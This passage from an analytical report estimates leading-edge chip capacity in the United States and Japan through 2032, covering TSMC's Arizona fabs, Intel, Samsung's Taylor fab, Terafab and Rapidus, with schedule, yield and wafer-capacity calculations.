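TSMC has numbered its Arizona fabs in the order it plans to build them. The dates below are for the start of volume production.

| Fab | Node | First date given | Later dates | Stage in December 2026 |
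|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4nm | 2024 | first half of 2025 | in volume production since late 2024 |
| 2 | 3nm | 2026 | 2028, then second half of 2027, now third quarter of 2027 | building complete, tools going in |
| 3 | 2nm and A16 | by the end of the decade | 2028 at the earliest | under construction since April 2025 |
| 4 | 2nm or newer | none | none | early construction since about April 2026 |
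| 5 | not confirmed | none | none | broke ground on 4 December 2026 |
| 6 | not confirmed | none | none | planned |

The first dates for fabs 1 and 2 come from an announcement by TSMC (2022), and the date for fab 3 comes from the NIST page on the company's CHIPS Act award.

Fab 1 began production in late 2024, just meeting TSMC's original date, though journalists often describe it as a year late. TSMC had postponed it to 2025, and in April 2024 NIST still expected high-volume production by the first half of 2025. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* puts output at 10,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a plan to reach 30,000.

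Fab 2 is about a year behind the date TSMC first promised, with production in 2027 instead of 2026, although it has a reputation for running ahead of schedule. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* calls 2028 the original schedule, which makes 2027 several quarters early. The expected delay was longer before customers began pressing for AI chips. SiliconANGLE (July 2025) reported that TSMC was speeding up fabs 2 and 3 by "several quarters" and that customers had already booked all of Arizona's capacity through the end of 2027.

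By VerWey's measure, fab 2 is slow even for the United States. TSMC had started construction by December 2022, so production in the third quarter of 2027 would come more than four and a half years later, nearly twice the American average for the 2010s. Some of that time was TSMC's choice, because it had little reason to hurry an expensive building while it was waiting to learn the size of its federal award and wasn't ready to buy the tools.

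In mid-October 2026, Wei told investors that crews were moving in and installing the tools, NOWnews reported. The plan allows about a year from the first tools to volume production. Fab 1 took twice as long. *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* (Shilov, 2022) reported that TSMC began installing Fab 1's tools in December 2022. The crews and engineers now have experience from one Arizona fab, so a faster second installation is believable, but TSMC has yet to show it can do it.

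TSMC has also changed which fab will make which chips. In April 2024 the company said fab 2 would make 2nm chips as well as 3nm. When the Commerce Department finalised the award that November, it listed fab 2 for 3nm and fab 3 for 2nm. America's first 2nm wafers therefore depend on fab 3. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that TSMC started building it only in April 2025.

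After the October investor call, 聯合新聞網 reported that fab 3 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, ahead of the previous target. If its tools take a year to install, as planned at fab 2, TSMC will have to start moving them in before the end of 2027, and a later start would be the first clear sign of delay.

TSMC has given no production date for the fabs after that. It confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun early construction on fab 4 and on its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The same article described a construction timeline that already ran beyond 2030 before the company added another $100 billion.

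Fab 5 is the first fab on a second plot, south of the original. President Trump attended the groundbreaking. People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局* reports that he said the fab would make the world's first 1.4nm chips. TSMC's statement listed A14, its 1.4nm process, only among the nodes planned for the two plots together. A14 is due in volume production in 2028, and Fab 5, which broke ground in December 2026, is unlikely to be ready by then, so the first A14 chips will almost certainly come from Taiwan.

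TSMC broke ground less than four weeks before the deadline for the 35% tax credit, so the timing is weak evidence of how soon it wants the fab.

### What the first fab has shown about yield and cost

TSMC says fab 1's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, and City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* repeats the claim, but the company hasn't published the figures. Customers' orders are better evidence, because Apple and AMD presumably wouldn't keep sending work to a fab that spoiled much of it. At the December ceremony, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*, AMD's chief executive said the company had shipped millions of its top server processors from Arizona. Apple's Tim Cook expected the plant to make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026.

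Cook's figure also gives a rough check on the fab's size. Assuming each wafer yields 500 good phone chips, 100 million chips take 200,000 wafers a year, or nearly 17,000 a month. AMD's orders would bring fab 1's total close to or above the 20,000 a month that Lien Hsien-ming gave for it. The estimate would be lower if many of Apple's chips were for watches, since more of these smaller chips fit on a wafer. Chip counts depend so much on chip size that in 2024 the Commerce Department could describe the full output of three Arizona fabs as "tens of millions" of chips.

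Good yields at 4nm are little evidence of how easily TSMC will achieve them at 2nm in Arizona. TSMC had years of experience with 4nm in Taiwan before it brought the process to Arizona. If it waits about three years to bring 2nm over, as it plans to, fab 3 should have the same advantage. Fabs that start a process soon after Taiwan does will have a harder time.

Cost is the clearer disadvantage. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, two points is about $3.5 billion. This figure covers Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and it probably includes the cost of preparing lines that are not yet producing chips for sale, so it can't be divided by Arizona's output to give an extra cost per wafer.

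Exyte's claim that an American fab costs twice as much probably applies only to construction, because the machines come from the same few suppliers and cost about the same anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that TSMC's November 2026 filing in Texas lists $8.6 billion for buildings and other property and $14 billion for tools and equipment. If the buildings and other property would have cost half as much in Taiwan, the same fab would have cost $18.3 billion there, making the American one 23% more expensive.

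The 35% credit is large enough to cover a difference of that size, but it does not directly reduce ongoing operating costs such as wages and imported chemicals.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

The Arizona plan has grown in five announcements.

| Date | Planned total | What it was to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | one fab |
| December 2022 | about $40 billion | two fabs |
| April 2024 | more than $65 billion | three fabs |
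| March 2025 | $165 billion | six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | probably four or more further plants |

These are running totals. At the December ceremony, Trump said the total had risen to $365 billion, after Wei joked that every meeting with the president seemed to cost him another $100 billion. TSMC told Taiwan's Central News Agency afterwards that it was still $265 billion, People News reported.

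Planned spending has grown much faster than the number of fabs. The total is 22 times the original $12 billion, but the highest count of logic fabs is ten. Newer nodes cost more per wafer, and the later totals also include packaging and research.

The count of ten fabs is also doubtful. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 facilities, with a combined eight fabs and packaging plants from the 2025 plan and four more. International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) counts these as ten fabs and two packaging plants, and TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) says the campus could reach ten fabs. Both counts assume that all four additional plants will make wafers, but Wei's "four or more" include packaging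 plants. TSMC lists six logic fabs and two packaging plants as under way, followed by "several more" logic fabs and an unstated number of packaging plants. A total of eight or nine logic fabs is more likely, unless TSMC adds to the plan again.

TSMC hasn't said when it will have spent the $265 billion, but it expects capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. If it spent 30% of that amount in Arizona each year, or about $19 billion, it would need 12 years to spend the $225 billion that remains after the roughly $40 billion planned for the first two fabs. The company expects to spend much more in the next few years than in the last few, and if it spent twice as much in Arizona each year, it would need six years. Much of the capacity that this money buys will therefore arrive after 2032.

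### The Texas proposal

TSMC is seriously considering a plant in Texas but hasn't decided to build it. On 23 November 2026 its Arizona subsidiary applied for a limit on school property taxes for a $22.6 billion site in Brazos County, near College Station. According to CNA's *TSMC unit seeks Texas property tax limit*, the site covers more than 3,200 acres, and the plant would make chips at 2nm or newer nodes.

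The filing projects construction starting in 2027, commercial operations in 2031 and full operations in 2032. It does not commit TSMC to buying the land. The state comptroller has recommended approval, but the school district and the governor have yet to agree. KXXV's *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility* quotes the county as saying the project also awaits TSMC's final investment decision.

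TSMC told Texas that the tax limit would decide whether it built there or in Arizona. That is hard to take at face value because the limit is worth about $354 million, or 1.6% of the investment, according to Tom's Hardware. To qualify, companies must also show that they are considering other sites, as Arizona Daily Star's *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* explains.

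The federal credit is worth far more and, at 35%, could reach $7.9 billion on a project of this size. A Texas plant that starts construction in 2027 would miss the end-of-2026 deadline unless Congress extends it. TSMC might still qualify by incurring 5% of the cost before the deadline, but it would have to commit more than $1.1 billion within weeks to a site it hasn't bought.

The talks about Elon Musk's Terafab project, in neighbouring Grimes County, are less advanced. Wei's condition that TSMC run any fab there conflicts with Musk's plans. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* quotes Musk as saying that "we will build and run the fab" and reports him saying that TSMC would at most sublease part of the complex. He is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028 but has acknowledged considerable uncertainty, according to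 Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Neither company has announced an agreement.

A forecast for 2028 or 2030 should therefore include no TSMC wafers from Texas. The Brazos County plant could add a little capacity in 2032. Tom's Hardware estimates that capacity for 20,000 wafers a month at 2nm costs $25 billion to $35 billion, so the plant's $22.6 billion would buy less than that.

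### Arizona's wafers in 2028, 2030 and 2032

TSMC doesn't publish the capacity of each Arizona fab. The estimates here use Lien's figures of 20,000 wafers a month for fab 1 and 30,000 each for fabs 2 and 3, and assume 30,000 for each later one. They also assume that:

- every new fab takes two years to reach full capacity after volume production begins, adding the same amount each month
- fab 2 starts volume production around the end of August 2027 and fab 3 at the end of 2028
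- fabs 4 and 5 take as long from the start of construction as fab 3, about three years and eight months, so that they start around the end of 2029 and August 2030
- fab 6 breaks ground a year after fab 5 and starts around August 2031.

At the end of 2028, for example, fab 2 will be 16 months into its 24-month ramp and have a capacity of 20,000 wafers, two-thirds of its full 30,000. Fab 1 will add another 20,000, and fab 3 will have only just started.

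The second column of estimates delays every fab except the first by a year. Fab 2's record supports that figure. The fab is about a year behind its original start date, and if its tools take as long to install as fab 1's did, it will start in 2028, a year later than currently scheduled.

| End of year | On schedule (wafers a month) | One year late (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
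| 2030 | 100,000 | 65,000 |
| 2032 | 160,000 | 135,000 |

A delay removes more than a third of Arizona's capacity in 2028 but only about a sixth in 2032, because the fabs will mostly have caught up by then. The possibility of delay also makes the 2030 figure less certain than it looks. Every fab that contributes to it is already under construction, but half of the on-schedule capacity comes from fabs 3, 4 and 5, which have no tools yet.

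Fab size is the other large uncertainty. If fabs 3 to 6 can each process only 20,000 wafers a month, in line with the Tom's Hardware estimate for 2nm, the on-schedule total for 2032 falls to a little over 120,000. If TSMC expands fab 1 to 30,000, every figure rises by 10,000.

The $100 billion added in July 2026 hardly affects any of these numbers. A seventh fab that broke ground at the end of 2028 would start production around August 2032 and have capacity for only about 5,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. TSMC could start building it sooner, and may do so given current demand. But it would then be building at least five Arizona fabs at about the same time as 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

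### What the 30% is a share of

TSMC forecasts that its overseas fabs will have 30% of the company's capacity at 2nm and newer nodes. Arizona's first two fabs make chips on older nodes, so they don't count towards that share.

TSMC has been less clear about the date. When it first gave the figure, in 2025, it was referring to Arizona once all six planned fabs were complete, and it named no year. In January 2026 executives said only that a significant share of 2nm capacity would be in the United States and that Taiwan would remain the main base, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The September 2026 version covered all overseas capacity, mostly in Arizona, over the next five years.

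The 2025 statement fits the fab sizes used above. At full capacity, fabs 3 to 6 would make 120,000 wafers a month, which is 30% of a 400,000 total. But TSMC should reach about that total as early as 2028, years before fabs 4 to 6 are full. To keep Arizona at 30% as the total grows, TSMC will have to build more than the original six fabs, so it may need the extra $100 billion to maintain Arizona's share rather than raise it.

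If fabs 3 to 6 stay on schedule, they would have capacity for about 85,000 wafers a month by the end of 2031, or 21% of the total projected for 2028. Reports collected by Tom's Hardware suggest a starting point of 90,000 wafers in 2026, which would make the 2028 total only about 260,000 and Arizona's share 33%. Neither share allows for growth after 2028. If the total grew by 20% a year for three more years, the shares would be 12% and 19%. If fabs 3 to 6 were also a year late, the shares would be 7% and 11%.

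On the published figures, Arizona is more likely to have 10% to 20% of TSMC's newest capacity by 2031 than 30%. It could reach 30% later in the 2030s if TSMC builds most of what it has announced. TSMC may have unannounced plans for larger fabs or an earlier start on the seventh and eighth, which could bring that date forward.

Under the SIA–BCG forecast, the US would have 28% of world capacity at 7nm and below in 2032, or at least 392,000 wafers a month. TSMC's Arizona fabs would supply 160,000 of those, about 40%, even if they stay on schedule. Nearly all of the other 232,000 would have to come from Intel and Samsung.

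## Intel's and Samsung's fabs in the United States

For the United States to reach a 28% share of leading-edge capacity in 2032, Intel and Samsung would have to supply most of the 232,000 wafers a month needed beyond TSMC's Arizona capacity. Both are adding capacity at the newest nodes, but Intel still makes chips mainly for itself, and Samsung's new fab has one large customer.

### Intel's 18A production

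Intel runs 18A, its newest process in volume production, at Fab 52 in Arizona and at its development site in Oregon. According to a broker's note described in TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026), the two sites together made about 30,000 wafers a month in mid-2026, roughly the planned capacity of one of TSMC's later Arizona fabs. The note didn't give separate figures for each site. The main products are Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Clearwater Forest, a server processor. Both are Intel's own designs, and neither is an AI accelerator.

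Intel has room to add capacity in Arizona. Large areas of Fab 52 still had no tools when reporters from the German site Hardwareluxx visited in 2025, according to its article *Erste Tools in Intels Fab 62 in Arizona* (2026). Intel has since begun installing tools in Fab 62 next door, which it expects to operate by the end of 2028. That date looks achievable because it allows about two years from the start of tool installation, twice as long as TSMC plans for its second Arizona fab. Intel hasn't disclosed Fab 62's capacity or assigned it a node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. TechSpot expects the fab to make 18A-P, an improved version of 18A.

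Intel's 18A yields have risen but are still hard to judge. In January 2026 an analyst at KeyBanc estimated them at 60%, compared with 80% for TSMC and 40% for Samsung, according to The Daily Upside's *Intel Rediscovers Key to Foundry Success*. In November Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the figure at 70%. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* notes that he didn't specify whether he meant chips that pass basic tests or chips good enough to sell. Intel had said earlier that 18A wouldn't reach industry-standard yields until 2027. In March its finance chief was still describing large differences between wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026).

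The broker's note was more optimistic. It put 18A near the low end of the range for mature processes, 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre. In the simplest model, defects land at random and any one of them ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With D at 0.1, a 70% yield implies a chip of about 3.6 square centimetres, much larger than the pieces of silicon Intel makes for laptops. Either 18A has more defects than the broker thinks or Tan was using a stricter measure of yield.

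The formula also shows why a good yield on laptop chips is weak evidence of a good yield on AI accelerators, which are much larger. If 70% of one-square-centimetre chips work, D is about 0.36. Microsoft's first Maia accelerator measures 8.2 square centimetres, and only about 5% of chips that size would be free of defects at that D, compared with 44% at a D of 0.1. The usable share would be higher than these figures because designers can switch off faulty sections of many defective chips, or join several smaller chips instead of making one large one.

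### Ohio and the condition on 14A

When Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022, it planned to start production in 2025. In 2024 it moved the start to 2027 or 2028, and in February 2025 to 2030 or 2031. In October 2026 Intel announced that workers had installed the first large roof truss, but it gave no new start date. Hardwareluxx considers the end of 2029 or 2030 the earliest realistic start, and reports that Intel slowed the project when money was short but has since sped it up.

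By then the Ohio site would probably make chips on 14A, the node after 18A. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it couldn't win a significant outside customer. Tan told employees that investment in the node would depend on confirmed customer commitments. This was sensible after years of building ahead of demand, but it made the site's opening depend partly on orders Intel didn't have.

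Intel now has more money and more demand. It sold $23 billion of new shares in the third quarter of 2026, and *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026) reports that it plans to raise capital spending in 2027 above the roughly $20 billion of 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Intel blick in den Quartalszahlen positiv in die Zukunft* (2026) says customers can now work with a nearly final version of the design kit for 14A, Intel's next node. TechSpot expects Intel to start volume production of 14A in Oregon, use Ohio as the second site and make chips for outside customers in volume from 2029. If Ohio opens in 2031 and customers need two or three years to prepare, Intel will need their commitments by 2028 or 2029.

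The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a 9.9% stake in Intel, but the deal brought Intel no chip orders. The terms let the government buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling the fabs to another operator. The stake also gives the government a financial reason to encourage American chip designers to use Intel. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel soon after the deal, but it has not announced that Intel will make its chips, and it had sold a quarter of its stake by the end of September 2026.

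### Intel's outside customers

Intel has announced outside customers several times, but with few details. These are the main ones that Intel or the customer has confirmed.

| Customer | Process | Announced | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek | 16nm class | 2022 | chips for connected devices |
| Microsoft | 18A | early 2024 | a custom processor, not identified |
| Amazon | 18A | September 2024 | a chip for linking AI processors |
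| US Defense Department | leading edge | September 2024 | secure production |
| not named | 18A-P | November 2026 | not disclosed |

Tan described the November deal as the first outside order for 18A, which seems to conflict with the earlier announcements, though those may not have been binding production contracts. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) suggests that the unnamed customer could be Microsoft, formalising an older plan. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor* (2025) relayed a report that Intel would make that processor on 18A or 18A-P, but neither company confirmed it. The customer could also be Apple, since press reports in May said that Apple and Intel were close to a deal.

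On the day of Tan's announcement, Intel also named Microsoft as a customer for EMIB, its method of joining several chips in one package. Microsoft can use EMIB for chips made elsewhere, so the deal doesn't necessarily fill any of Intel's wafer capacity.

The first outside designs have also taken longer than Intel planned. *Intel 18A Status Update* (Smith, 2024) reported that Intel expected a customer to finish an 18A design in the first half of 2025. 18A-P, the process for the new customer, entered risk production (small early runs used to find defects) only in June 2026. If Intel waits for Fab 62 to produce 18A-P in volume, it won't ship large outside orders from Arizona before 2029.

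Intel's foundry still appears to get most of its revenue from Intel's own divisions. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter, and subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its divisions from the company total. If all of those internal sales came from the foundry, outside customers paid it about $0.4 billion, or 6% of the foundry's revenue. The foundry lost $1.9 billion in the quarter.

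### Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas

Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021, with a budget of $17 billion and production due in the second half of 2024. Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026) reports that the date has slipped to 2025, then to the second half of 2026, and now to 2027. The latest delay was partly due to Samsung's decision to drop its planned 4nm process and go straight to 2nm.

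Construction of Samsung's fab stalled in 2024 because the fab had no committed customers and the process had yield problems, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (2026). As Samsung reduced the project's scope, the Commerce Department cut its funding offer from as much as $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion. The planned investment tied to the award is now more than $37 billion, over twice the original budget.

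The project's prospects changed in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033. Samsung will share production of Tesla's AI5 chip with TSMC and make all of its successor, AI6. These chips run AI models in cars, robots and data centres, so Taylor, unlike Fab 52, will add directly to American production of AI chips.

Tesla's contract would still fill only a small part of Samsung's Taylor fab, which Samsung wants to expand to about 50,000 wafers a month. Spread over 2027 to 2033, the $16.5 billion contract is worth about $2.4 billion a year. That would buy about 6,500 wafers a month at the $30,000 that TSMC reportedly charges for a 2nm wafer, or about 9,800 at an assumed discounted price of $20,000. Tesla would then use between 13% and 20% of the planned capacity. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the contract value a minimum and expects to order several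 times as much. That could fill much of the fab, but Tesla hasn't committed to those extra orders.

Samsung began moving equipment into its fab in Taylor, Texas, in April 2026. One report gave early October as the latest start for trial production, but a later one, the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026), gives December, with mass production in 2027. Samsung finished its version of the design for Tesla's AI5 chip only in July (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). AI6 has slipped by about six months, so its volume production may not start until late 2027.

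Estimates of Samsung's 2nm yield, all from outside the company, range from 40% to 80%. KeyBanc gave the lowest, 40%, in January. Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production* (2026) gave 50% to 60% in April, and Tom's Hardware later put it near 55%. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), a Russian report from September, gave the highest, about 80%, citing unnamed sources. Since Taylor wasn't yet in production, these figures describe lines in South Korea, and a new fab usually starts with lower yields, even with the same machines.

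Samsung can afford a slow start better than most companies. *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production* (Kim, 2026) cites analysts who attribute about 94% of Samsung's second-quarter operating profit to memory, while the division that includes the foundry lost money. But if yields at Taylor disappoint, Samsung may not win more customers. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) lists Broadcom, a large designer of custom AI chips, only as a potential customer, though CNews treats Broadcom's order as settled.

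### Terafab and other new projects

A capacity forecast should count a new project only if it has a site, equipment orders and a credible date. Musk's Terafab project, which covers two sites in Texas, now only just meets that test. Tesla broke ground on a development fab at the first site, in Austin, in April 2026, and Musk confirmed in July that Tesla had ordered tools for it (Chen 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab*). But SIA–BCG's rules exclude research fabs like this one from capacity.

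The production fab is in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, where SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, plans an initial investment of $16.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026) says contractors had begun foundations by September and SpaceX had reportedly ordered equipment in April. The fab would use Intel's 14A process, but it would not bring orders to Intel's Ohio site.

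On an October earnings call, Musk called his late-2028 target for volume production "highly aspirational" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). SemiAnalysis expects the fab to start operating in late 2029 and reach volume by mid-2030. SemiAnalysis's forecast is more believable, because even Intel doesn't plan volume production of 14A until the second half of 2028.

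SpaceX hasn't published a wafer capacity. At $25 billion to $35 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month, or fewer if the first phase also includes memory and packaging. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) describes a county filing that put the investment at $55 billion and possibly as much as $119 billion, but those sums aren't tied to dates or equipment orders.

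TSMC's proposed plant in Brazos County fails the test because TSMC hasn't bought the land. Samsung's second fab in Taylor also fails it for now. CNews reports that Samsung plans to start building the fab before the end of 2026 and finish by 2030, and has asked suppliers to certify tools for it, but hasn't settled its detailed specifications.

### How close this comes to 28%

The estimates below use the same two-year ramp as the earlier ones for TSMC. They assume that:

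- Intel raises 18A capacity at its existing sites from 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028
- Fab 62 and Ohio's first fab have capacity for 30,000 each and start production at the end of 2028 and the end of 2030
- Taylor starts in mid-2027 and reaches 50,000
- Terafab's production fab starts in mid-2030 and reaches 10,000.

| Capacity at end of year (wafers a month) | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
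|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, existing 18A sites | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Intel, Fab 62 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Intel, Ohio | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 37,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Terafab | 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 87,500 | 132,500 | 170,000 |

Intel and Samsung would have a combined American capacity of 170,000 wafers a month in 2032, which is 62,000 short of the 232,000 they would have to provide. With TSMC's 160,000, American capacity would reach 330,000 wafers a month. That is 24% of the world total if the total is still the 1.4 million that SEMI forecasts for 2028, and 20% if capacity outside the United States stays at 1.3 million. If capacity elsewhere grows to 1.9 million, the American share is 15%. If every future fab opened a year late, these shares would be two or three percentage points lower.

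Two more fabs of 30,000 wafers each would close the gap in the easiest case. Samsung's second Taylor fab could be one of them. Intel could also convert older lines. The table omits some of Intel's existing capacity between Intel 7 and 18A that counts as newer than 10nm. A 28% share is therefore possible by 2032, but only if world capacity grows slowly and companies finish more capacity than they have firmly planned.

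### When capacity adds few chips

Even that share would count fabs at their full installed capacity, whether or not they had orders. For example, if Samsung had equipped its Taylor fab in 2024 as planned, the American share of capacity would have risen even though the fab would have had no committed customers and a process with poor yields.

Two hypothetical fabs can each process 50,000 wafers a month, with 60 large chips on each wafer. Fab A is busy and runs a mature process. Fab B has a yield of 55% and runs at 50% utilisation, about the level of Samsung's foundry lines in late 2024.

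| | Fab A | Fab B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (wafers a month) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Utilisation | 95% | 50% |
| Wafers processed | 47,500 | 25,000 |
| Yield | 80% | 55% |
| Good chips a month | 2,280,000 | 825,000 |

Each fab has half of the pair's capacity, but Fab A makes 73% of the chips. Finding customers would help Fab B more than fixing its yield. It would make about 1.57 million chips at 95% utilisation and its present yield, compared with 1.2 million at an 80% yield and its present orders. In practice the two problems are connected, because processing wafers teaches engineers how to remove defects, and customers avoid a fab with many defects.

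The same arithmetic applies to countries. If the United States had 20% of world capacity but all its fabs ran like Fab B and the rest of the world's ran like Fab A, it would make about 8% of the chips. American fabs are unlikely to all do that badly, since customers had booked the capacity of TSMC's Arizona fabs through 2027. Intel's and Samsung's fabs are more likely to resemble Fab B, especially in their first years.

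### Why customers may come anyway

The best reason to expect these fabs to fill is that TSMC can't meet demand. In March, Zeng (2026) found in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* that advanced nodes were in short supply, TSMC's 3nm lines were full and large American chip designers had begun evaluating 18A-P. In Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*, the analyst Ben Bajarin says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are struggling to get TSMC capacity for their own general-purpose processors. Using a somewhat worse process that is available may suit them better than waiting in a long queue for TSMC's.

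Samsung has already benefited. Its utilisation recovered after 2024, and CNews cites Reuters reports that Samsung's 4nm line in South Korea has been full since late 2025 and that the company has raised some prices by up to 15%. Zeng also lists an AI accelerator for Nvidia among Samsung's recent orders.

Intel may not need many outside customers to keep its fabs busy. Hardwareluxx reports that Intel can meet only about half of the demand for its chips, and Tan expects the market for server processors to grow as much as fivefold in five years. The weak PC market will offset some of this demand, but Intel's Arizona fabs seem unlikely to run short of work before 2029. But the wafers Intel uses for its own processors are unavailable to companies that want AI accelerators.

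Scarce capacity at TSMC is a weaker reason to expect customers to turn to Intel and Samsung in the early 2030s than it is now. By the time customers have moved their designs to another foundry, TSMC will have opened many of the fabs it is now building. If AI demand slows, customers will probably cut orders at their second supplier first. Intel's Ohio fabs and Terafab are due to open in about 2030, when TSMC may have capacity to spare.

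## Japan, South Korea, Europe and China against the forecasts

The SIA–BCG report by Varadarajan and colleagues forecasts that Japan, South Korea, Europe and China will together have 22% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2032. The report doesn't convert those shares into wafers, but SEMI's world totals allow a rough estimate. The table uses SEMI's 2028 total of 1.4 million wafers a month at 7nm and below, and a total of 2 million, which is roughly world capacity in 2032 if it kept growing by 10% a year.

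| Region | SIA–BCG share, 2032 | Wafers a month, world total 1.4 million | Wafers a month, world total 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5% | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| South Korea | 9% | 126,000 | 180,000 |
| Europe | 6% | 84,000 | 120,000 |
| China | 2% | 28,000 | 40,000 |

Starting from zero in 2022, Japan and Europe would each need about three or four new fabs of 30,000 wafers a month.

### Rapidus

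Japan has two projects that would count as leading-edge. One is Rapidus, the state-backed start-up in Hokkaido, which is trying to turn IBM's 2nm technology into a production process. It plans to begin mass production at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*.

Rapidus made good early progress, opening its pilot line in April 2025 and producing working 2nm transistors by July. In these gate-all-around transistors, the gate (the part that switches the current on and off) surrounds the channel on all four sides instead of three, so less current leaks. Three years from founding to working transistors is fast, though IBM had already built a prototype in 2021 and has about ten engineers on site in Hokkaido.

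People who spoke to Bloomberg said that, as of November 2026, Rapidus had not made a working SRAM cell, which it needed to do by the summer to stay on schedule. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, concludes that mass production in 2027 is at risk.

SRAM is the fast memory built into a processor. A cell usually has six transistors, which have to match each other closely, and an advanced chip has hundreds of millions of cells. If each cell has a probability p of failing and the chip has N cells, then:

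chance that every cell works = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If one cell in every 100 million fails, only about 14% of chips with 200 million cells would have a fully working memory. At one failure in a billion, 82% would. Designers include spare cells, so chips can tolerate some failures, but a company that has not made a single working cell is far from either failure rate.

Bloomberg's sources also described trouble controlling dust in the clean room and said the project was at least several months behind schedule, according to UDN's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*. Rapidus declined to discuss the technical details but said it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of Japan's 2027 fiscal year (October 2027 to March 2028).

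Less than two weeks after Shilov's article, Rapidus postponed part of that plan. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that the company now expects to make some 2nm chips by March 2028 and others in the year ending March 2029 or later. A spokesperson said that advances in AI had led potential customers to ask for more demanding specifications. UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年* relays a Nikkei report that attributes the delay more to technical bottlenecks. Both explanations may be true, but the company had an obvious reason to prefer the first.

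The delay affects the AI chips that Rapidus most needs to sell, because its large orders depend on AI. According to Nikkei, customers could get the design kit for a standard version, meant for cars and robots, in early 2027, but the kit for the high-performance version needed for AI won't be ready until about 2028. A design kit contains the rules and transistor models that engineers need to lay out a chip. TSMC works with customers two to three years ahead of production, so AI chips designed with a 2028 kit would probably reach volume in 2030 or 2031. Rapidus's output in fiscal 2027 will be small.

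*Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) noted that Rapidus had no committed volume customer in July. In February, its chief executive had said it was in talks with more than 60 companies. Committing a product to an unproven process costs a chip designer far more than holding talks, and a designer could hardly commit before seeing a finished design kit.

Money is a smaller problem, because nearly all of it comes from the state. The Japanese government had provided ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to NHK figures in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). In the February funding round, 32 companies, including Sony, Toyota and SoftBank, invested ¥167.6 billion (Rapidus, 2026), about 6% of the two amounts combined. This private total includes money from the government-affiliated Development Bank of Japan.

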